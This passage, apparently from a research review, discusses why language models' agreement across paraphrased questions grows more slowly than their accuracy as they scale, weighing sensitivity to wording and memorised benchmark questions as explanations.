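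Sensitivity to form can explain the lag only if it also persists as models grow, and the evidence on that is mixed. When only the syntax changes, the larger ALBERT is much less consistent than the smaller one, which fits ALBERT's small gain in overall agreement. The larger RoBERTa, however, is slightly more consistent than the smaller one. Larger LLaMA models handle unidiomatic templates better than smaller ones, but not ungrammatical answers.

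Faghih and colleagues propose that two equivalent questions may produce different internal representations and attention patterns, so the model retrieves the fact for one wording but not the other. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the models' internal computations, and the clustering that Elazar and colleagues found in BERT's vectors did little to explain BERT's inconsistency.

Accuracy could also rise faster than agreement if larger models had memorised benchmark questions from their training data. They would then do better on the standard wording without knowing the facts any better. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain the changes they see, because models also often succeed on a paraphrase after missing the original. Memorisation also seems to explain little of the lag in agreement in their results for Qwen3 on TruthfulQA. Between 1.7 and 32 billion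 parameters, accuracy rises by 48 points in the original wording and by 43 points averaged over the paraphrases. Memorised wording could account for some of the five-point difference, but even without it, accuracy would have risen far more than label agreement.
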